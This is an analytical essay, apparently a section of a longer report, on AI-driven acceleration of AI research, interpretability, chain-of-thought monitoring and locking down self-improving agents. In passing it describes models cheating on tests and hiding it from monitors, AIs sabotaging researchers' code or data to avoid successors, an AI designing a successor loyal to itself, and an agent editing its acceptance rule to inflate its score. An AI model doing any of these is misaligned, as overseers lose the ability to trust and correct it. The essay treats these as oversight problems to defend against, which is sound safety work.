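People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an early-2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet thought the tools had made them faster (METR, 2025). The tools have since improved so much that the measured slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what developers believed and what the trial found is still a reason to treat surveys with caution. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

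Counting code can overstate progress. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased how much code developers wrote but not how much software the firms shipped. Human review appears to be one of the bottlenecks. Anthropic likewise expects review to hold back AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

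Readable code could ease that bottleneck. In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than human code, but by mid-2026 they thought it was about as good. An automated reviewer now checks each proposed change. Anthropic's test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. The reviewer is a useful filter, but it misses too many bugs for reading code to replace testing.

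### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

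Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025.

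The result surprised some experts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet produce major advances in the central parts of training a model, although researchers reported some "signs of life". If the estimate is right, progress roughly doubled without any model redesigning itself. The published figures don't separate the gains from faster coding, more experiments and better ideas, so they can't show whether a deeper understanding of networks contributed.

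The evidence on bottlenecks would help most with that question, but Anthropic removed it from the public version. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that finding.

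### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers must work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress, because their work is only one input to it. Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

The estimate uses effective compute, a single measure that combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up compute to match the newer model's performance with the older algorithms. If the newer model uses twice as much compute, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

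Let s be the share of past growth that came from better algorithms. If growth in training compute stays on its old path, then

overall speed-up = s × (speed-up in algorithms) + (1 − s)

To double the overall pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if s = 1/2, or 2.5 times as fast if s = 2/3. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

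Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute stays fixed, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that the gain in labour must now be around tenfold, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days of work time per calendar day. Anthropic staff have informally estimated a similar gain, of about 12 times.

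That agreement is limited evidence, because the answer depends heavily on the assumption that progress scales with the square root of labour. Tripling the speed of progress would take about 5 times as much labour if the power were 0.7 instead, and about 39 times as much if it were 0.3.

The same model gives a rough estimate of the benefit of clean code. If the 7.5% token saving makes labour 8% more productive, algorithms would improve about 4% faster, because √1.08 is about 1.04. If algorithms account for half of all growth, overall progress would speed up by 2%.

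### How training runs limit the gain from understanding

Cotra's formula has no upper limit, since enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. That seems too generous, because a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish. Suppose that a fraction f of the time behind each improvement goes on training runs, and that better understanding makes the rest of the work k times as fast. Then

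speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

| Share of time on training runs | Rest of the work twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.11 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If runs take up 80% of the time, even instant analysis makes improvement only 25% faster. By this formula, algorithms can improve 2.5 times as fast only if runs originally took up at most 40% of the time. METR's estimate therefore suggests that Anthropic wasn't spending most of its research time waiting for runs, or that AI has helped it get more out of each run.

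Understanding can raise the limit if it reduces the number of runs. Suppose again that runs take 80% of the time. Halving the number of runs cuts the total time by 40%, which makes improvement 1.67 times as fast, a bigger gain than making everything else instant. In the formula (c + e) / p, a better theory of networks would speed improvement mainly by raising p, the share of candidates that help, or by replacing some evaluations.

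Accounts from and about the companies fit the view that experiments are expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that most compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity because research has many potential bottlenecks, including compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate. Anthropic similarly writes that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how soon it gets the results.

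Some people doubt that automation will get past these limits. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, as saying that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of recursive self-improvement. METR found that progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the strongest version of this view. But the finding doesn't show how much further progress can speed up before experiments become the main constraint.

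### What automated experiments have found

Autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, shows how much automated research can do without a theory. An agent changes the training code, trains a small model for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the model's error on unseen text falls. Karpathy tried it on nanochat, a compact project for training language models. According to Philipp Schmid's essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, about 700 experiments produced about 20 changes that also helped in larger training runs. Together, these changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

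From these figures, p is about 3%, or one useful change per 35 experiments. The average useful change cut training time by about 0.6%. At five minutes each, all 700 experiments would take about 58 hours, compared with about 1,400 hours if each ran to the two-hour target. Most of the saving therefore came from using small models as stand-ins for larger ones, which requires no understanding of how the weights work. A reader that recognised half of the failures in advance, without rejecting any useful changes, would have cut the number of experiments from 700 to 360.

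Experiments on small models are a useful shortcut only if their results carry over to large ones. Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Knowing why a method works might help predict such failures, and may save the most compute here because failed experiments at full scale use much more of it.

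The 2025 *Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* comes closer to testing the value of a description. It is based on a public contest in which people try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. In each of 19 tasks, the agent gets one record-holder's code and tries to match the speed of the next record. It may also get hints about how the next record-holder did it, as pseudocode, a plain-English description or a short paper. No agent recovered more than about a fifth of the human improvement without hints, while the best recovered a little under half with all three kinds.

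A good description therefore helped a great deal. But the hints described the change the agent had to make, so they came close to giving it the answer. An agent that studied its own design would have to find the change itself. Even with the hints, the agents lost more than half of the improvement when they implemented the change. Khatri's coding agents similarly knew the relevant rules but applied them wrongly.

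Those agents used models from early 2025, and models have become much better at implementation since then. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats, so success depends on understanding ordinary code and getting fast, exact feedback. It doesn't require knowing what the trained network computes.

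Claude also relies on trial and error for messier problems. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, while a person would normally need two or three days. Claude could read the settings and test each one separately, so it did not need a theory of the failure to find the cause.

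Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's choice had been poor, the test shows progress between models, not that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

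Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a Princeton-led study that found agents can do much of the engineering in AI research but still struggle to choose original and useful directions. Schmid expects agents to raise any score people set as a target, but thinks people still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

### Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI called Agent-4 works out how its own circuits function and simplifies their disorganized learned habits into a compact, orderly design. It uses this design for its successor, Agent-5, which is far more capable and serves Agent-4's goals.

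The clean redesign comes late in the scenario, after hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 have already made algorithmic progress about fifty times faster. They would make it faster still if they didn't have to wait for compute to run experiments. Most of the earlier acceleration in the scenario therefore comes from the amount and speed of AI labour. The redesign results from rapid self-improvement and then contributes to it. Mowshowitz judges that METR's findings put the real world several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, but those findings concern the earlier stage, not the redesign.

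Growth models are more explicit about what drives the acceleration. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's 2025 paper on a software intelligence explosion considers what would happen if AI fully automated research into AI software while the supply of chips stayed the same. Much depends on a number r, the number of times software improves twofold when the total research effort so far doubles. If each doubling of software quality also doubles the rate at which AI systems do research, then

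time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows.

The model has no separate term for legibility, so any effect would have to come through the amount of useful research or through r. If a legible design made all research 20% more productive, every doubling would take 17% less time, but the ratio between the durations of successive doublings would stay the same. A process that was going to slow down would start faster but still slow down.

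Legibility would matter more if opaque designs became harder to improve with each generation. If r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. If growing complexity also added 15% to the work in every round, each doubling would take about 2% longer than the last, and the acceleration would disappear. Orlanski and colleagues saw code deteriorate in this way when agents kept extending their own programs. Nobody has measured whether successive generations of AI models have a similar problem, and better tools for reading and testing them could offset it.

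## Legible or opaque designs: the choice for safety

If opaque designs do become harder to improve with each generation, a developer who fears an intelligence explosion might prefer them. But an opaque system is also hard to check for dangerous behaviour. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) states that models people don't understand are both harder to improve and riskier to rely on.

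The dilemma is fairly mild for scaffolds. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, clean code cut an agent's token use by only 7% to 8%, so a company that kept its scaffold messy would slow the agent slightly and make its reviewers' work much harder. For weights, nobody knows how much speed a readable design would add, and the safety benefit could be far larger than for scaffolds.

### Inspecting the network

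Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that many of the risks of AI come from opacity. He points out that developers can't tell whether a model is deceptive just by talking to it, since a deceptive model would hide it. His long-term goal is something like a brain scan. Developers would scan a model for faults, correct them by training, and scan it again. In a trial at Anthropic, one team deliberately trained a fault into a model, and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

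*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports an earlier version of this idea. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability research, sees interpretability as a second chance, because developers who find that a model has learned the wrong thing can discard it and train another. This works only while the model isn't actively deceiving the interpretability tools. With recursive self-improvement, developers would have to inspect every successor as well.

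Amodei wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Interpretability tools can already help auditors find hidden behaviours, but nobody can yet explain how all the parts of a large network work together. Researchers also lack a standard way to audit each other's findings. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. A regulator could hardly approve a self-modifying system on such evidence.

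### Proving that a system is safe

A developer may not have to read a network to trust it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
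- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it will not.

For a drone, the world model might cover wind and motors, and the specification might require the drone to stay out of a certain area. The network that flies it could remain opaque, but people would need to be able to check the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing can provide enough confidence that an AI system is safe, since users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced failures to under 0.4% per decade.

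The proof is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at one in a thousand and 1,000 steps, this guarantees only about 37%. With ε at one in 100,000, it guarantees 99%.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems* and expect that the most powerful deployed systems will not be neural networks. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would turn these into ordinary code with a proof that a machine can check. They argue that networks are powerful because gradients make them easy to train, and that code could run the same algorithms just as well after training. This seems too optimistic for language models, since much of what they have learned may be a vast number of loosely related facts and habits that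 no compact algorithm can reproduce.

Their plan also shows how closely legibility for safety and legibility for speed are linked. They recommend dividing code into small parts with separate proofs, because finding two short proofs is much quicker than finding one long one. If each added symbol doubles the number of possible proofs, finding two proofs of 20 symbols means searching about 2 million possibilities, while finding one proof of 40 symbols means searching about a trillion. But a system made of small, precisely specified parts is also close to what the early theorists wanted for a seed AI.

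Tegmark and Omohundro would restrict who can change the rules. An AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. That program can be short enough for people to read, and one such checker has only about 300 lines of Python. They also propose "meta-contracts", enforced by secure hardware, to determine who may change the safety rules and how, for example by a vote.

AI has become much better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2023, so this part of the plan now looks more realistic. Writing the specification is still difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a provably safe general AI is feasible and notes that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant.

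These objections are much weaker for narrow properties. "Nobody can log in without valid credentials" is easy to specify, and so is "this agent cannot write to the folder that contains its tests". A proof of the second property would be useful for a self-improving agent even if nobody could define harm.

### Reasoning that people can read

Most current models work through hard problems in a written chain of thought before they answer. Overseers can read some of the models' reasoning in these chains, though the network that produces them is opaque. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommend using a second AI system to read the chains and flag signs of misbehaviour.

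Their main argument is that a transformer has to pass any long enough series of reasoning steps through its chain of thought. While the model processes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to the earlier layers only as part of the text the model has written. People can usually understand the chain of thought because the model learned to write from human text.

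Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could easily lose this advantage. Heavy reinforcement learning might let chains of thought drift from ordinary language, and training a model to write harmless-looking chains might teach it to hide its intentions. New architectures could also let models reason entirely in their activations. The researchers recommend that developers measure how well a monitor can use the chains, publish the results, and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if training makes its reasoning harder to monitor.

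Researchers have since worked on both measuring and repairing the chains. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to score them for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning they contain. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain helps to predict its answer:

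reward = [log P(answer | its own chain) − log (average P(answer | each sampled chain))] / length of the answer

Suppose a model writes four chains for the same question. If an answer has an 80% probability after its own chain and 0% after the other three, the average is 20%, and the formula's numerator is log 4, about 1.39. If the answer has an 80% probability after every chain, the reward is zero, because its own chain added no information. A penalty for changing which answers follow from a given chain discourages the model from inventing a private code.

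Anwar and colleagues tested this on a model that had learned to pass visible programming tests by cheating and to hide the cheating from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. In another test, they trained a model to write shorter chains, which made the chains less informative. The new training recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length.

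These results show that developers can reverse some losses of readability. But the monitor still missed over 60% of the cheating, and a model that can do more of its reasoning in its activations needs to write less of it down. Readable chains of thought also reveal little about which weights to change, so they probably help oversight more than they help a system redesign itself.

### Whether to share what interpretability finds

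Nate Soares supports interpretability research but thinks that its success could be dangerous. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) guessed that researchers were not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI. But he expected that if they ever understood networks well enough to make a large difference to safety, they would come across major capability improvements first. He thought they should then share their work only within a network of people committed not to use it to advance capabilities. He considered it more urgent to stop publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

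Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, recommend deciding case by case whether to publish. Researchers would first show work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. Hobbhahn and Chan found that interpretability had led to very few capability gains, but suspected that this was because it didn't work very well yet. They expect its usefulness for capabilities and for safety to grow roughly in proportion. They warn that a few publications are likely to have most of the impact, so we can't infer much about the risk of a major paper from five harmless minor ones.

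Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who contributed an opinion to their post, worries more about secrecy and paralysis. He thinks researchers should choose projects that clearly favour safety, and that newcomers in particular should stop worrying that their first paper will speed up AI. Another contributor, Stephen Casper, notes that many methods for making networks interpretable also make them perform worse. The sparse networks described earlier are an extreme case.

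A commenter replying to Soares compares interpretability tools with cars and software libraries, which improved through thousands of small changes by their users. Keeping the tools secret would prevent that. The commenter would accept AI being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then inspect their models fairly easily.

Neither side had much evidence in the debate over H3, an architecture inspired by research on induction heads. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one researcher argued that no such capability gain had lasted in the best models. Another replied that interpretability had produced just as few improvements in safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts the study of attention sinks as a source of "numerous fundamental improvements", but researchers found the gate adopted in large language models by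 comparing variants and explained it afterwards.

So far, withholding interpretability tools would have done little to slow AI development. Capability researchers can also make good progress without understanding a model, by trying hundreds of changes and keeping the ones that lower its error. Safety researchers have no equally good substitute for understanding, since tests can miss rare failures and a deceptive model may behave well when tested. Withholding the tools would therefore probably hurt oversight more than it slowed development.

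That could change. Another reply to Soares notes that trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, which gives companies more reason to look to interpretability for ideas. A tool that explained an entire network would be a much stronger case for restricted release than anything researchers have published so far.

### Opacity as a brake

Opacity might also discourage an AI from improving itself. The usual argument is that a capable AI would seek greater ability because it helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) replies that a more capable successor could threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that advanced AI could threaten people. The successor might have different goals and enough power to get its way. Salib uses "want" only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

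An AI could try to avoid this risk by giving its successor the same objective function, the formula that determined its rewards in training. This formula is readable and easy to copy, but a model may learn a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. Salib cites an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. In a new world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. If its goal was partly to collect keys, copying the reward formula would not copy that goal.

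The learned goal is somewhere in the weights, and the AI can't find it any more easily than people can. An AI that retrains itself takes the same risk as one that builds a separate successor. In a shorter version of the argument on the Alignment Forum, Salib adds that an AI probably couldn't stop retraining just before its goals changed unless it had solved interpretability. Exact copies would keep the AI's goals, but if its goal refers to itself, the copies could become rivals.

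In the full paper, Salib predicts an AI's behaviour from the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Starts improving, then pauses until it can align a successor |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing |
| Recognise first | Waits until it can both improve and align |
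| Align first | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks AIs will most likely learn to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, then how to improve themselves, and then how to align the improved systems. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Progress should therefore level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easy enough for AIs to learn first, people could probably solve it too.

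The argument is a useful correction to the assumption that every capable AI would seek to improve itself, but AIs' reluctance to do so is unlikely to be a reliable limit on self-improvement. It only restrains systems that have fairly stable goals and act to protect them. Salib excludes tool-like systems that lack even a basic model of their own goals, and people could use such systems to improve AI. Also, if some AIs decline to build successors and others don't care what their successors' goals are, the indifferent ones will do most of the improving.

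The brake also doesn't clearly apply to current self-improving agents. They change their scaffolds but not their weights, so any goals stored in the weights mostly stay the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine's self-editing is therefore no evidence against Salib's argument, but it does show that a common form of self-improvement can avoid the problem.

Competition would further weaken an AI's reluctance to improve itself. Even if every AI preferred not to, each might do so for fear that the others would. Salib suggests that AIs could cooperate by showing each other their code, but concedes that they would have to understand it. Opacity therefore gives an AI a reason to hold back but also makes it harder to confirm that others are holding back.

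Developers can also order the training. *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* includes the objection that if an AI becomes able to improve itself, its makers will have it do so. Salib agrees that people might themselves push AI past human ability, and suggests that AIs could prevent this by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code. Such sabotage would be a serious loss of control for a developer, even if it slowed progress. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic shows no sign of a plateau, though people still direct the research there.

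Opacity might also slow self-improvement only temporarily. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a trained network might work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that could understand itself. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 does something similar. Until that happened, developers who had relied on opacity would have been unable to read the system that designed the new AI.

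### Who reads, who edits and who approves

Much of the dilemma comes from assuming that anyone who can understand a design may also change it. A developer can decide separately who may read a design, who may edit it, and who approves a new version for use. Soares's proposal restricts outsiders' access to the design. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write code, but a checker that the AI cannot change would have to approve it. Dalrymple and colleagues would approve a system based on a proof, even if nobody could read its network.

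Suppose a coding agent's scaffold has two folders. One holds its tools and prompts, and the other holds its improvement procedure, which includes the instructions for diagnosing failures, the tests, and the rule for accepting a new version. Everyone, including the agent, can read both folders, but the agent can edit only the first. A separate program runs the tests on another machine, and a person approves each version that passes.

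Suppose the agent solves 30 of 60 test tasks and runs out of time on 20 others. It can propose a faster search tool, which the separate program tests. If it could also edit the improvement procedure, it could exclude those 20 tasks from its score. The score would rise from 50% (30 of 60) to 75% (30 of 40) without any improvement in the agent's work. A reviewer could spot this in the changed lines, but only if the new procedure still required a review.

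An opaque network retrained on similar tasks may have learned to work faster or to recognise tests and exploit them, and the list of changed weights won't show which.

| | Readable, procedure locked | Readable, fully editable | Opaque network, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer can read | Every changed line | Every changed line, if a review still takes place | Test results, chains of thought and partial findings from interpretability |
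| What the agent can change | Tools and prompts | Also the tests and acceptance rule | Its weights, if it controls the training |
| Who approves a version | A person, after independent tests | Possibly the agent's own code | Whoever controls the tests and release |
| Main remaining danger | A harmful edit that passes both checks | A corrupted measure of progress | A harmful change that nobody can see |

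Locking the procedure that proposes improvements may not slow the agent much. In coding, the hyperagents gained nothing from being able to edit it. They did gain on other tasks unless people adapted the fixed procedure by hand, so a lock may require more human engineering. Even in those experiments, the researchers kept the evaluation out of the agents' reach.

A read-only folder isn't enough by itself, because an agent that can write and run programs could build a second improvement procedure among its tools and use that instead. The developer therefore has to control which version runs and what it can access, since those controls still work if the agent ignores the official procedure. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that only a boundary outside a program's reach can guarantee a rule.

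Human approval takes a larger share of the resources needed for each improvement as the agent gets faster. In the earlier illustration, an improvement took 200 units of resources. If reviewing a candidate takes 20 units, reviewing only the successful one raises the total by 10%, to 220, while reviewing all 20 candidates raises it to 600. If AI later cuts the resources needed to propose and test candidates to a tenth, an improvement takes 20 units without review and 40 with review of the successful candidate. That review now doubles the total, so a company in a race has a much stronger reason to drop it.

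Readable code makes each review quicker. If a clear scaffold halves the reviewer's work, the last figure falls from 40 to 30. This makes self-improvement faster, but also makes the company less likely to give up human approval.

### Auditing changes to the scaffold

Outside auditors need to know when a system has changed enough to require another assessment. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tie new assessments largely to training, for example to the end of a training run. Companies already test their models with good scaffolds, but they may not examine changes made to a scaffold between assessments. All of the Darwin machine's progress came from changes outside its weights, so a check of the weights alone would have missed it.

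One proposal is for auditors to also track whether a scaffold is expanding what the agent can do. If a system only makes more attempts with the same tools, auditors can estimate its limit. If it trains its model during use, a check of the weights will reveal the change. That check will miss new tools and changes in how the system divides up tasks, so auditors need a record of those. Some alarms would be false, because a scaffold can grow while its gains shrink.

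The proposal rests on the untested hypothesis that a new scaffold can extend what an unchanged model can do. If the suggested experiment found no such effect, an audit of the model alone would miss nothing on the scaffolds tested. Until someone runs the experiment, the Darwin machine's results are reason enough to keep the records. Keeping them takes little work because version control already stores every changed line.

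The Darwin machine produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, so a full assessment after every edit would be impractical. An auditor could instead require one whenever the agent gains new permissions, anyone changes the tests or the acceptance rule, or small gains since the last assessment add up to a set amount. The tests need particular attention because an agent that can rewrite them can raise its score by making them easier.

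Tests can also be wrong without any cheating. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran their scoring program on 50 patches they knew to be correct, it rejected 23. They found the faults only because they already knew the right answers. Auditors could run the same check after every change to the tests, using a set of good and bad solutions that the agent can neither see nor edit.
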